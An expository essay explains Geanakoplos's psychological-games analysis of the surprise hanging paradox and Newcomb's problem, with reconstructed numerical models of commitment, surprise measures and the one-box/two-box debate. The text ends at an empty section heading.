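# Geanakoplos's psychological-games analysis of Newcomb's paradox and the hangman's paradox

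## The two puzzles and games in which beliefs affect payoffs

In July 1996, the economist John Geanakoplos of Yale University's Cowles Foundation issued a discussion paper, *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*. It treats two old philosophical puzzles as problems in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several people do. In the hangman's paradox, a judge promises a prisoner a surprise execution. In Newcomb's paradox, a person chooses between boxes that a near-perfect predictor has already filled. Geanakoplos argued that in both puzzles, having an attractive option leaves someone worse off because it changes what others expect of him.

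Geanakoplos's argument requires psychological games, in which a player's payoff may depend on what players believe as well as on what they do. This account of the paper is based on its published abstract. The numerical models are reconstructions that fit the abstract, not Geanakoplos's own notation, figures or proofs.

### The surprise hanging

On a Sunday, a judge tells a prisoner that the executioner will hang him at noon on one of the next five weekdays, and that the day will be a surprise. He will not know the day of his hanging until the knock on his cell door.

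The prisoner reasons that he cannot be hanged on Friday, because if he were still alive on Thursday afternoon, he would know the hanging was the next day and it would not surprise him. With Friday ruled out, if he were still alive on Wednesday afternoon, he would expect to be hanged on Thursday, so Thursday is impossible too. The same reasoning rules out Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday, and he concludes that he cannot be hanged on the judge's terms. He is then astonished when the executioner comes on Wednesday, just as the judge announced he would be.

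The puzzle is also told as a surprise examination. In *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, Chow (1998) thought the earliest version was probably Lennart Ekbom's surprise drill. Chow counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle and found no agreement on how to resolve it. Most of the discussion concerns what the prisoner, or the student, can know or deduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Paradoxes* defines a test as a surprise if and only if the student cannot know its day beforehand. On that definition, the philosopher D. J. O'Connor argued in 1948 that the announcement defeats itself, so a teacher who wants to surprise a class should not announce the test. The logician W. V. O. Quine replied in 1953 that the elimination argument shows only that the student does not know the announcement to be true.

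Chow explains a more formal approach, in which the elimination gets past the last day only if the students read the announcement as a statement about itself: there will be an examination, and nobody can deduce its date in advance using this announcement as a premise. Logicians can write this statement down rigorously, but it is self-contradictory, so the teacher presumably meant something else.

Geanakoplos instead asked a practical question, which day an executioner should pick if he wants to surprise the prisoner "as much as possible". A teacher planning a surprise test faces the same problem. The logician considers only whether the date can be deduced, whereas "as much as possible" makes surprise a matter of degree. The executioner also becomes a player with his own aim, who has to think about what the prisoner expects and can change his mind on any morning of the week. Geanakoplos concludes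 that if the executioner cannot commit in advance to a random schedule, he cannot surprise the prisoner at all.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the other puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Nozick restated it in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), which he wrote as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. A Being has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including choices in the situation you now face. One box contains $1,000, and a second, opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

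The Being has already made its prediction. It put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw that you would take only that box. It left the box empty if it foresaw that you would take both or let some random event decide. You know all this, and the Being knows that you know. Nozick suggested picturing the Being as a graduate student from another planet or as God, and Geanakoplos chose God. A plainer word for the Being is "predictor", and the two choices are usually called one-boxing and two-boxing.

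| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing compares average payoffs. If the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make, one-boxing yields 1,000,000p dollars on average. Two-boxing yields 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing has the higher average payoff when p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance.

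The case for two-boxing doesn't depend on how likely the opaque box is to contain the money. The money is either already there or not, and your choice can't change that. In either column of the table, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more. Two-boxing is therefore a dominant option, meaning that it pays more than the alternative whatever anyone else does or believes.

Of the first 148 letters readers sent to the magazine, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Nozick pointed out that two-boxers fully expect to go home with $1,000, rather than to outwit the predictor, and still think taking both boxes is right. The one-boxers who wrote in tended to miss this. For Geanakoplos, the chooser's misfortune is having the second, dominant choice at all, because its presence changes what God expects of him.

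### How an extra option can hurt

Having more choices can make you worse off. This is a familiar fact in game theory, though it sounds like another paradox, and a small example is enough to prove it.

Osborne (2002), in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, describes an ordinary game as consisting of players, a set of actions for each, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Numbers called payoffs represent these preferences. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching while the others keep their actions the same. In Osborne's account, each player chooses the best action given her belief about what the others will do, and every such belief is correct. He justifies the assumption of correct beliefs by players' long experience against many different opponents. This justification fits buyers and sellers better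 than a prisoner about to be hanged, who has no such experience.

Now take two players, Row and Column. Row at first has only one action, Up. Column chooses between Left and Right. Row gets 3 if Column plays Left and 1 if Column plays Right. Column gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so Column plays Left and Row gets 3.

Give Row a further action, Down, which pays 4 against Left and 2 against Right. Column's tastes run the other way when Row plays Down: Right is then worth 1 to Column and Left is worth 0. With Row's payoff written before Column's, the game is:

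| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Down is dominant for Row because it gives him 1 more than Up whatever Column does. Column can see this, expects Down, and plays Right. Row now gets 2 instead of the 3 he got before. He has made no mistake, because going back to Up while Column plays Right would cut his payoff to 1.

It matters that Column knows about Down, because if Row had acquired the option in secret, Column would have kept playing Left and Row would have received 4. Promising to play Up doesn't help Row either, because if Column believed the promise and played Left, Row would do better by breaking it.

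Row cannot commit in advance to a plan that he is unable to revise later. If he could give up Down and let Column see that he had, he would get 3 again. He could do better still by committing to a random plan. Suppose he commits to playing Up with probability q and Down otherwise. Column earns q on average from Left and 1 − q from Right, and so plays Left whenever q is above one half. Row then averages 3q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − q, which approaches 3.5 as q falls towards one half. Having Down as an option therefore benefits a player who can commit to using it only some of the time. The executioner in the hangman's paradox would very much like to make this kind of random commitment.

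Geanakoplos claimed that both puzzles are analogous to this phenomenon, but he did not call them instances of it in the ordinary framework, because there payoffs depend only on actions. In the table, Row suffers because of something Column does. The prisoner takes no action and only forms expectations, but whether the executioner succeeds depends on those expectations, which the table cannot represent.

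### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Geanakoplos analyzes the puzzles using psychological games, which he had introduced with David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti seven years earlier in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). Their starting point was emotion. One of their examples, which Amegashie (2006) quotes in *A Psychological Game with Interdependent Preference Types*, has a man deciding whether to give a woman flowers. She may be unhappy because she expected flowers and got none. She may also be unhappy without having expected any, if she believes that he thinks she is expecting them, because not bringing them then shows that he is willing to disappoint her. She gets no flowers in either case, but how bad that is for her depends on what she believes and on what she believes about his beliefs.

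Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, set the old and new forms of payoff side by side. Write Z for the set of ways the game can end. In an ordinary game a player's payoff is a function of the ending alone:

u: Z → ℝ

In the 1989 framework it is a function of the ending together with the player's beliefs before play begins, which belong to a set M:

u: Z × M → ℝ

Each element of M is a whole ladder of beliefs. At the bottom is what the player thinks the others will do. Above that is what she thinks they think, and so on up without limit. (Battigalli and Dufwenberg themselves later enlarged M, to let in beliefs that change during play.)

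Beliefs about beliefs also occur in ordinary games with private information, where a player may wonder how able her rival is and how able the rival thinks she is. Those beliefs concern facts settled before the game starts, and the modeller specifies them at the outset. In a psychological game, the beliefs that enter payoffs concern how people will play, which the modeller has to predict. So the payoff of an ending is unknown until someone has solved the game.

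Solving it calls for a new notion of equilibrium. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, restate the 1989 definition compactly. Let σ be a list of strategies, one for each player, and b a list of beliefs, with bᵢ for player i. The pair (b, σ) is a psychological equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. b = β(σ), where β(σ) stands for the beliefs that match σ exactly. Everyone expects what will in fact happen, expects the others to expect it, and so on.
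2. uᵢ(bᵢ, σ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, σ′) for every player i and every σ′ that differs from σ only in player i's own strategy. Nobody gains by changing strategy.

The belief bᵢ is the same on both sides of the inequality. When a player considers another action, she holds all beliefs fixed, including other people's beliefs about her, and asks only whether that action would give her a higher payoff. If payoffs don't depend on beliefs, the definition reduces to Nash's.

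### The taxi tip

A taxi ride makes the definition concrete. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Abi tips her driver, Ben, and feels guilty if she gives him less than she thinks he expects. She starts with w dollars and leaves a tip of m, a whole number of dollars between 0 and w. Her guess at what Ben expects is μ. Her payoff is

u = w − m − 2·max(μ − m, 0)

The last term is guilt. It is zero if she tips μ or more, and otherwise lowers her payoff by the equivalent of two dollars for every dollar her tip falls below μ.

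Suppose she has $20 and thinks Ben expects $5. If she tips $5, her payoff is 15. If she tips $4, she keeps an extra dollar but feels two dollars' worth of guilt, so her payoff is 14. A tip of $6 also gives 14, since she would already feel no guilt at $5. Tipping nothing gives 20 − 10 = 10. Her best tip is always μ, the amount she thinks Ben expects.

*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (2020), a later survey by the same two economists, replaces the 2 in the formula with a general weight θ. Matching the expected tip is best for Abi whenever θ is above 1. When θ is below 1, Abi minds the guilt less than losing the money it would take to avoid it, so tipping nothing is her dominant option, whatever Ben expects.

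Abi's best reply is m = μ, and beliefs are correct when Ben expects the tip she leaves and she knows that he does. Any tip from nothing to the full $20 meets both conditions if everyone expects it, so there are twenty-one equilibria of this kind with whole-dollar tips. An ordinary game could not produce them, because Abi is the only person with a decision to make. If her payoffs depended on the tip alone, $3 and $5 could not each be strictly better than every other tip.

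Of these equilibria, Abi would most like the one in which Ben expects nothing, which is worth 20 to her. But if Ben expects $5, she cannot reach it by tipping nothing, because in the second condition his expectation stays at $5 while she varies the tip, and tipping nothing then yields 10. She would need Ben to have a different expectation, and she can no longer choose it at the end of the ride.

In the taxi example, the person whose expectations matter is at least a party to the transaction. Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through an example from the 1989 paper that is closer to the prisoner's situation. Someone submits a proposal, which is equally likely to go to a hostile reviewer, who always prefers to reject, or to a sympathetic one, who likes proposers to be confident. Rejecting is worth 1 to the sympathetic reviewer, and accepting is worth six times the chance of success that he thinks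 the proposer expects.

Let q be the probability that the sympathetic reviewer accepts a proposal that reaches him. The overall chance of success is q/2. In equilibrium the proposer expects this and the reviewer knows it, so accepting is worth 3q to him. There are three consistent solutions. If q = 0, accepting is worth nothing and he rejects. If q = 1, it is worth 3 and he accepts. If q = 1/3, it is worth 1, the same as rejecting, so he is willing to randomise.

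The proposer's payoff depends on the chance of success he had expected: success gives him 1 plus twice that chance, and failure subtracts eight times it. His average payoff is 0 when q = 0, −8/9 when q = 1/3 and −1 when q = 1. Of these three cases, he does worst at q = 1, where his proposal has the best chance, because his hopes are highest and he still meets the hostile reviewer half the time. Although he makes no move in the game, his expectations help determine what the sympathetic reviewer does, much as the prisoner's expectations help determine what an executioner who wants to surprise him can achieve.

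## Why the executioner cannot surprise the prisoner

The executioner must hang the prisoner on one of n days. Each morning the prisoner assigns probability q to dying that day. If the executioner comes that day, he earns the prisoner's surprise, 1 − q. This is 0 if the prisoner was certain he would die that day and 1 if he thought it impossible.

The formula 1 − q is a reconstruction, but a natural one. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, measure surprise by how far a person's beliefs have just moved, and describe Geanakoplos's definition as similar. When the knock comes, the prisoner's belief that he will die today rises from q to 1, a change of 1 − q.

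### Working back from Friday

Suppose the prisoner is still alive on the morning of Friday, the last day. He knows he will be hanged that day, so q = 1 and the executioner's payoff is zero.

On Thursday, the executioner gets a payoff of 1 − q from hanging the prisoner and 0 from waiting. If q is below 1, hanging him is strictly better, so the executioner is certain to do it. But then a prisoner with q below 1 has misjudged his chances, and a psychological equilibrium requires correct beliefs, so q must be 1. The executioner's payoff on Thursday is therefore also 0, which puts him in the same position on Wednesday as he was in on Thursday. The argument repeats for each earlier day, back to Monday. The executioner hangs the prisoner on Monday, and the prisoner is not surprised because he fully expects it.

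The executioner has no positive reason to prefer Monday, since he earns 0 then and would earn 0 on any later day. But if there were a real chance that he would wait, the prisoner's q would be below 1, and the executioner would no longer want to wait. The same result holds for any measure of surprise that is zero when the prisoner is certain and positive otherwise.

Anyone who distrusts backward induction can get most of the way without it. Consider the days on which the executioner might really come. On the last of them the prisoner is certain, so that day pays 0. The executioner will mix several days only if they all pay the same, so they must all pay 0, and that is possible only if there is just one such day. It has to be Monday, because on any earlier morning the prisoner would expect nothing and a hanging would earn 1. (Backward induction is still the natural way to settle what the prisoner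 would believe if he woke up alive on Tuesday, an event to which he gave probability zero.)

The prisoner in the story also reasoned backward from Friday, but he concluded that he could not be hanged. In the game, the prisoner is certain to be hanged, but the executioner cannot surprise him.

### What a binding schedule would be worth

If the executioner can commit to a random plan, the best he can do with two days is to toss a coin to choose between them. The prisoner knows about the coin and gives Monday a probability of 1/2, so a Monday hanging earns the executioner 1/2 and a Tuesday hanging earns him 0, for an average of 1/4.

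The problem is that if the coin lands on Tuesday, waiting will earn the executioner nothing, while going to the cell on Monday anyway would earn him 1/2. Unless something forces him to follow the coin toss, he will go on Monday. The prisoner can work this out, so he expects to die on Monday whatever the result of the toss.

For a longer week, let V(n) be the highest average surprise with n days left. If the schedule gives this morning a probability of q, the executioner earns 1 − q with probability q, and otherwise carries on with one day fewer. His average is

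q(1 − q) + (1 − q)V(n − 1)

This is largest when q = (1 − V(n − 1))/2. Substituting that value gives

V(n) = ((1 + V(n − 1))/2)², with V(1) = 0

The value is about 0.25 for two days, 0.39 for three, 0.48 for four and 0.55 for five. It would be 0.72 for ten days and 0.89 for thirty. Without commitment, the value is zero for any number of days.

Every morning until Friday, when waiting is no longer possible, the executioner is also tempted to cheat because hanging the prisoner at once earns more than waiting. On Monday of a five-day week, the best schedule sets q at about 0.26. Hanging the prisoner that morning would earn 0.74, while following the schedule into Tuesday would earn only 0.48 on average.

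In a five-day week, a binding schedule would earn the executioner 0.55, but he loses all of it if he is free to change his mind. Geanakoplos attributes this loss to having extra options.

Ely and colleagues point out that writers of murder mysteries have a similar problem. After many clues against the butler, a writer would like to reveal on the last page that the maid did it. But if readers expect tricks like this, they stop believing the clues, and their opinions hardly change until the final paragraph. To surprise them, the writer must be willing to write some books in which the butler is guilty. Similarly, the executioner must be willing to sometimes hang the prisoner on Friday, when the hanging is no surprise.

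*Epistemic Paradoxes* objects to choosing the date at random because chance may pick Friday, the last day, when the prisoner would be certain of being hanged. This objection is decisive if the judge has guaranteed a surprise, but an executioner who wants the highest average surprise can accept the risk. Removing Friday from the schedule wouldn't help, because the prisoner would then be certain on Thursday.

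### Surprise on a logarithmic scale

Chow reports an unpublished version of the commitment problem by Karl Narveson. A teacher gives one quiz a week and wants it to be as surprising as possible on average. Narveson measured surprise by −log q instead of 1 − q. This measure underlies Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and it has the advantage that the surprises of independent events can be added together.

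Here are his best probabilities for a five-day week, next to those that follow from the formula for V(n):

| Measure of surprise | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − q | 0.258 | 0.226 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| −log q (Narveson) | 0.1620 | 0.1654 | 0.1713 | 0.1844 | 0.3169 |

The two schedules shift probability in opposite directions. On the first measure, surprise can never exceed 1, so the executioner gains little by making an early date very unlikely and does better to move probability away from Friday. On the logarithmic measure, halving q always adds the same amount of surprise, however small q already is. The executioner therefore does better to keep the early days unlikely and leave more probability for Friday, even though Friday itself is never a surprise. Which days the executioner should favor thus depends on how surprise is measured,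 which the original story does not specify.

In 2000, the mathematicians Borwein, Borwein and Maréchal used convex analysis to solve Narveson's problem for a week of any length. The best schedule is unique and its probabilities always rise through the week, as Borwein explained in *Maximizing Surprise* (2005). In very long weeks, the last day is about 2.13 times as likely as the first. If the event can happen at any instant, the best plan is to make every instant equally likely. In *Surprise Maximization* (2020), Eshragh reached the same schedule more simply by dividing the total probability among the days, working back from the last.

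These authors all assume that the teacher will keep to the schedule, but Narveson's recursion shows how much she would want to break it. On each day before Friday, giving the quiz at once is worth exactly 1 more than carrying on. On Monday, giving it is worth 1.82 and carrying on is worth 0.82, while the whole schedule is worth 0.98 on average.

### When predicting is a move

Others who treated the puzzle as a game reached different answers. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1988) came closest to Geanakoplos's method in *Information Dependent Games*, which Geanakoplos cites. In their games, payoffs depend on the players' predictions as well as their strategies, and they used a version of the surprise test to prove that common sense cannot be common knowledge. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla (2008), in *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics*, describe this result as an impossibility theorem: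 no way of playing the game is consistent with the predictions. They object that the teacher still has to do something, and the theorem gives her no guidance. Geanakoplos's executioner does have an equilibrium to follow, though not one he would like.

Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla think ordinary games are enough. In their two-day models, the teacher decides each day whether to give the exam, and the students decide whether to anticipate it. The teacher most prefers an exam the students didn't anticipate and least prefers one they did. The students' preferences are the reverse.

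In one version, the exam must take place on the second day if the game gets that far, but a false alarm on the first day ends the game. Suppose, for illustration, that each side scores 1 for its best outcome, 0 for its worst, and 1/2 for a false alarm. In equilibrium, the teacher gives the exam on day one with probability 1/3, and the students anticipate it with probability 2/3. The teacher's expected score is then 1/3 whatever she does on day one, and the students' is 2/3. The exam surprises the students with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

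The teacher can therefore surprise the students without any commitment. The students have to decide whether to act on a probability, and they lose something if they act at the wrong time. Knowing the teacher's exact odds doesn't remove that risk. The prisoner has no such decision to make, only a belief, which is correct in equilibrium.

Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla claim the same result for a version in which a false alarm doesn't end the game, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs they state. Both sides in that version care only about the final outcome, so the students lose nothing by anticipating the exam every day, and they will be ready whenever it comes. The teacher cannot surprise them in any equilibrium, just as in Geanakoplos's game. The only difference is that she may give the exam on either day, because the students' readiness is a policy and doesn't have to match the actual probability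 of an exam that day.

They say this version covers an earlier model by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who in 1998 compared the surprise exam to repeated matching pennies. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In the exam version, the students win a day if they prepare and the exam comes, or if they relax and it doesn't. The teacher wins otherwise, including when the students prepare and there is no exam. If the first day's result still counts when play continues, she gives the exam on day one half the time, the students prepare for it three-quarters of the time, and she catches them unprepared with probability 1/8. If the first day's result doesn't count, there is no surprise.

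### Paying the executioner for false alarms

The same change can let the executioner surprise the prisoner, and it doesn't require the prisoner to do anything. Suppose the executioner also earns q whenever the prisoner expected to die that day with probability q but survived. Survival also changes the prisoner's belief, from q to 0.

Suppose there are two days and the prisoner expects to be hanged on Monday with probability q. Hanging him on Monday gives the executioner a payoff of 1 − q. Waiting gives him q on Monday and nothing on Tuesday. If q is below 1/2, he is certain to come on Monday, and if q is above 1/2, he is certain to wait, so the prisoner's belief is wrong in both cases. At q = 1/2 the executioner is indifferent and willing to decide by tossing a coin, which makes the belief correct. This is the only equilibrium. His average payoff is 1/2, and he doesn't need anyone to make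 him follow the coin toss.

Squaring the payoffs gives a sharper comparison. Let a hanging earn (1 − q)² and each false alarm earn q². If the executioner comes with probability q, one morning's average payoff is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

This equals the average from the original game, so the best committed schedule for five days is unchanged and still worth 0.55. But the executioner is now willing to follow it. On Monday, hanging the prisoner gives him 0.74², or 0.55. Waiting also gives him 0.55, from 0.26² for the false alarm plus 0.48 for the rest of the week.

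Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters*, give a general reason for this. They measure surprise by the error of an imaginary forecaster who knows the odds and makes the best possible forecast. When a person values surprise in this sense, the lottery that is best for him in advance is also a best reply once the forecast is fixed, so he has no reason to depart from that lottery. Squared error fits their definition, but the original payoff of 1 − q doesn't, because it penalises the forecaster only when a hanging happens, so the forecaster would predict a hanging every day.

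The executioner's failure therefore depends on the assumption that he wants only the hanging itself to be a surprise. That assumption seems right, because the judge promised a surprising death, and a prisoner who dreads Monday and then survives it has had a different kind of surprise. The assumption is less clearly right for Geanakoplos's other question, how to give a surprise test. Students who cram for a test that doesn't come have lost an evening, and a teacher who counts that in her favour can keep them uncertain without a binding schedule.

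### Whether this answers the prisoner

According to Chow, resolving a paradox means first stating the argument precisely, with its terms defined and its assumptions explicit, and then finding the fault in it. He warns that a precise version may lose what was puzzling about the original, in which case it evades the paradox. Because the original is vague, he thinks that whether a version captures it is partly a matter of opinion, and that several versions may do so equally well.

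Geanakoplos's game offers a possible explanation of the prisoner's mistake. The prisoner ruled out Friday because a Friday hanging wouldn't surprise him. But in the game, the executioner must hang him by Friday and only wants to surprise him. A hanging without surprise is therefore possible, though it would disappoint the executioner. The prisoner was justified in concluding that he wouldn't be surprised, but he had no reason to think he would live.

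Geanakoplos's analysis fits the first half of the story better than the second. The judge announced the surprise as a fact, and on Wednesday it came true. In the game's equilibrium, however, the prisoner dies on Monday, expecting it. The story's prisoner is outside that equilibrium because he has convinced himself that q = 0, the belief that gives the executioner his highest payoff. Models with random dates explain the surprise better. Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla treat it as one possible result of a random choice that could also have led to the last day, though people who tell the story leave that outcome out. A binding schedule would explain Wednesday in the same way, but Geanakoplos's executioner doesn't have one.

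An analysis of the executioner's incentives also does not explain why the elimination argument sounds so convincing. *No Surprises* attributes the argument's appeal to the base rate fallacy, the common mistake of neglecting how likely something was to begin with. On that account, the argument should become less convincing with each day it eliminates.

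## Newcomb's problem: why the extra option costs the chooser

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem as a choice about whether to take the small box, since the agent gets the opaque box either way. Geanakoplos claims that the agent would be richer if someone removed this extra option, leaving him nothing to decide.

### With and without the small box

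Let b be the probability the predictor gives to one-boxing. In this reconstruction, the opaque box is worth 1,000,000b dollars on average, as it would be if the predictor filled it with probability b. The man's payoffs are:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000b
- two-boxing: 1,000,000b + 1,000

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more at every value of b, so the chooser must take both in a psychological equilibrium. Equilibrium beliefs must be correct, so b is 0, the opaque box is empty, and he leaves with $1,000.

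There is no other equilibrium. Suppose the man took one box and the predictor was certain that he would. The predictor's belief would be correct, and the man would get $1,000,000. But with that belief fixed at b = 1, he could get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and in an equilibrium nobody can gain by changing strategy.

Without the small box, the man has only one possible action. The predictor expects it, so b is 1 and the man gets $1,000,000. The option of taking an extra $1,000 has therefore cost him $999,000.

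The result doesn't depend on the exact formula. Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees any randomising, so the box holds $1 million when b is 1 and nothing when b is lower. Two-boxing still pays $1,000 more whatever b is, and the equilibrium is the same.

A man who could commit himself before the prediction would escape the loss. Suppose he binds himself to one-box with probability p, and the predictor knows p. Then b = p, and his average payoff is

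1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

The man's payoff keeps rising until p reaches 1, so his best plan never includes taking the small box. He therefore loses nothing if someone takes that option away. The executioner, by contrast, needed several possible days for his best schedule.

The man's payoff depends on b, the predictor's belief, but the 1989 framework lets a player's payoff depend only on his own beliefs, as Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out. A strict version would replace b with the man's estimate of b, just as Abi's guilt depended on what she thought Ben expected. The equilibrium would be the same, because his estimate of b is correct there. But the substitution is awkward here, because the contents of the box depend on what the predictor actually believed. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's own framework lets a payoff depend directly on other people's beliefs.

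### Why the two-boxer is poor

Geanakoplos attributes the man's loss to having "an extra dominant choice". Taking both boxes is still his best choice in the equilibrium, because the opaque box is empty and leaving the small box behind would cost him the only $1,000 available.

Two-boxers already had an explanation of why they end up poorer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis answered the taunt in his title by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because there was no million to be had when they chose. He quoted the moral Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew in 1978, that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis preferred "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

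Geanakoplos's comparison explains the loss without assuming that anyone is irrational. The man without the small box gets the million, and he hasn't behaved irrationally, because he had no decision to make. The predictor rewards people it expects not to take the $1,000, and even a perfectly rational man won't take it if it isn't there.

This avoids a difficulty that Lewis found in his own reply, which was meant to show that even one-boxers must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. One-boxers rate a choice by how much money they would expect to have, given that they make it. Lewis imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave the million only for people who make the irrational choice by this standard. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box becomes a sign that the million is there, which makes it rational by the same standard. The same thing happens if that choice is taking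 both boxes. The announced policy contradicts itself, so one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor could reward what they consider irrational, except by surprise. Lewis conceded that the argument was a standoff.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, analyses a similar offer. Adam may take one box or two, each containing $10, and will receive a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. If he makes either choice in order to win the bonus, that choice is rational, so he doesn't get the bonus. Gaifman thinks Adam should ignore the bonus and take both boxes for $20, although someone who chose on a whim might be surprised to receive the $100.

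Gaifman finds Lewis's reply unconvincing because Newcomb's predictor rewards a specific action, which anyone can choose. A game of chicken favours people who place less value on their lives, and people can't change how much they value their lives. But someone who keeps taking both boxes and finding one empty can start taking only that box. Gaifman compares Lewis to a gambler who has seen a coin land tails 90 times in 100, still bets on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical, and could likewise blame his losses on discrimination by nature.

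Gaifman also illustrates the case for two-boxing vividly by imagining that the chooser's family and friends can see into the opaque box. Whether they see a fortune or nothing, they want her to take both boxes, and she knows it. He finds this argument strong but thinks the evidence of many rounds, in which one-boxers get rich, should outweigh it.

In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a fictional two-boxer defends herself by changing the measure of success. She concludes that rational choosers stand out in the long run for the wealth they create rather than the wealth they have. By that measure, the man in the game does well, because taking both boxes gives him $1,000 more than he would otherwise have had.

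A one-boxer agrees with Geanakoplos that a man who isn't offered the small box gets the million, but denies that a man who is offered it must do worse.

### Holding the prediction fixed

The disagreement arises from how a psychological equilibrium tests a change of strategy. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) points out that checking whether a list of strategies is an equilibrium involves only the beliefs of people who all expect exactly those strategies. The test therefore leaves out what the predictor would have believed about a man with different intentions.

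In the taxi example, this is reasonable because Ben has no special insight into Abi's choice. But Newcomb's predictor has a record of foreseeing what people do, whichever choice they make. A one-boxer therefore thinks that if the man had been going to choose differently, the prediction would have been different too.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) distinguishes the two positions by what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Two-boxers assume the prediction would have been the same, so a correct prediction could have been wrong, while one-boxers assume the predictor would still have been right. According to the paper, Nash equilibrium relies on the two-boxer's assumption, because it holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player looks for a better one. Psychological equilibrium applies the same assumption to beliefs.

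A little algebra shows how much depends on this. If the man one-boxes with probability p, his average payoff is

1,000,000b + 1,000(1 − p)

If b is fixed, raising p only loses him part of the $1,000, so his best choice is p = 0. If b always equals p, the formula becomes 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), and his best choice is p = 1, which is worth $1,000,000.

One-boxing can be better even if the prediction doesn't follow his choice perfectly. Suppose that moving from certain two-boxing to certain one-boxing would raise b by k. His payoff would then change by 1,000,000k − 1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever k is above 0.001. This is equivalent to the 50.05% accuracy threshold from the average-payoff argument.

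The payoff with b = p is also the one the man would face if he could commit before the prediction. The one-boxer in effect treats a choice made in front of the boxes as an earlier commitment. The two-boxer replies that the man may wish he had committed earlier, but it is now too late.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) connects the two arguments with rival theories of rational choice. The one-box argument is often seen as applying evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for. The two-box argument can be seen as applying causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Because the equilibrium test holds the prediction fixed, it already relies on causal reasoning. The test therefore gives a one-boxer no new reason to take both boxes, though it shows why a two-boxer ends up with less money.

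### Two ways to factor the probabilities

Wolpert and Benford (2018) argue in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that the one-boxer and the two-boxer are playing different games. Let y be your choice and g the predictor's guess. The joint probability P(y, g) describes how often each choice occurs with each guess, and there are two ways to factor it.

The one-boxer, whom Wolpert and Benford call Fearful, uses

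P(y, g) = P(g | y)P(y)

You set P(y), the probability of each choice. You cannot change P(g | y), the probability of each guess given your choice, which the predictor's algorithm determines. If the algorithm is accurate enough, your average payoff is highest when you take one box with certainty.

The two-boxer, whom they call Realist, uses

P(y, g) = P(y | g)P(g)

The predictor sets P(g), and you set P(y | g). Because you don't know the guess, you must choose with the same probabilities whatever it was, so the formula reduces to P(y)P(g). Taking both boxes is then best for every P(g).

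To see why these are different games, suppose you decide by tossing a fair coin. In Fearful's game, the predictor can still be right 90% of the time, whichever way you choose. When it has guessed that you will take one box, there is a 90% chance that you do. In Realist's game, you take one box half the time regardless of the guess, so the predictor is right only half the time. You therefore can't have the freedom of Realist's game while the predictor has the accuracy of Fearful's. Wolpert and Benford prove that this conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, not just for a perfect predictor.

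They conclude that Newcomb's question is badly posed, and that the answer is clear once someone specifies which game is being played. They also note that ordinary game theory could represent Fearful's game only in two stages, with you moving first and the predictor responding to what it sees, whereas in Newcomb's story the predictor moves first.

The contrast is clearer if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice. Fearful then worries that the predictor can see what he did. Realist must believe that he can hide his choice completely, so that the predictor can only guess at random.

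The test for a psychological equilibrium matches Realist's game, since it varies the man's choice while holding the prediction fixed. But the equilibrium also requires the prediction to be correct. This is possible because Wolpert and Benford's proof makes an exception for choices made with certainty. A man who always takes both boxes, or always takes one, does so whatever the prediction was, and a predictor can still be right about him every time. Both outcomes are possible in either game, and the games differ only in what would happen if the man changed his choice.

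Wolpert and Benford's Realist relies on being able to choose independently of the guess, but Lewis made no claim to be unpredictable and wrote that two-boxers knew what to expect. He could accept that his choice was excellent evidence about the contents of the box and still deny that it affected those contents. Wolpert and Benford want to avoid the idea of causation, so they cannot fully describe his position. Geanakoplos's equilibrium describes it better, because the chooser expects the opaque box to be empty and takes both boxes anyway.

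### A predictor with a move to make

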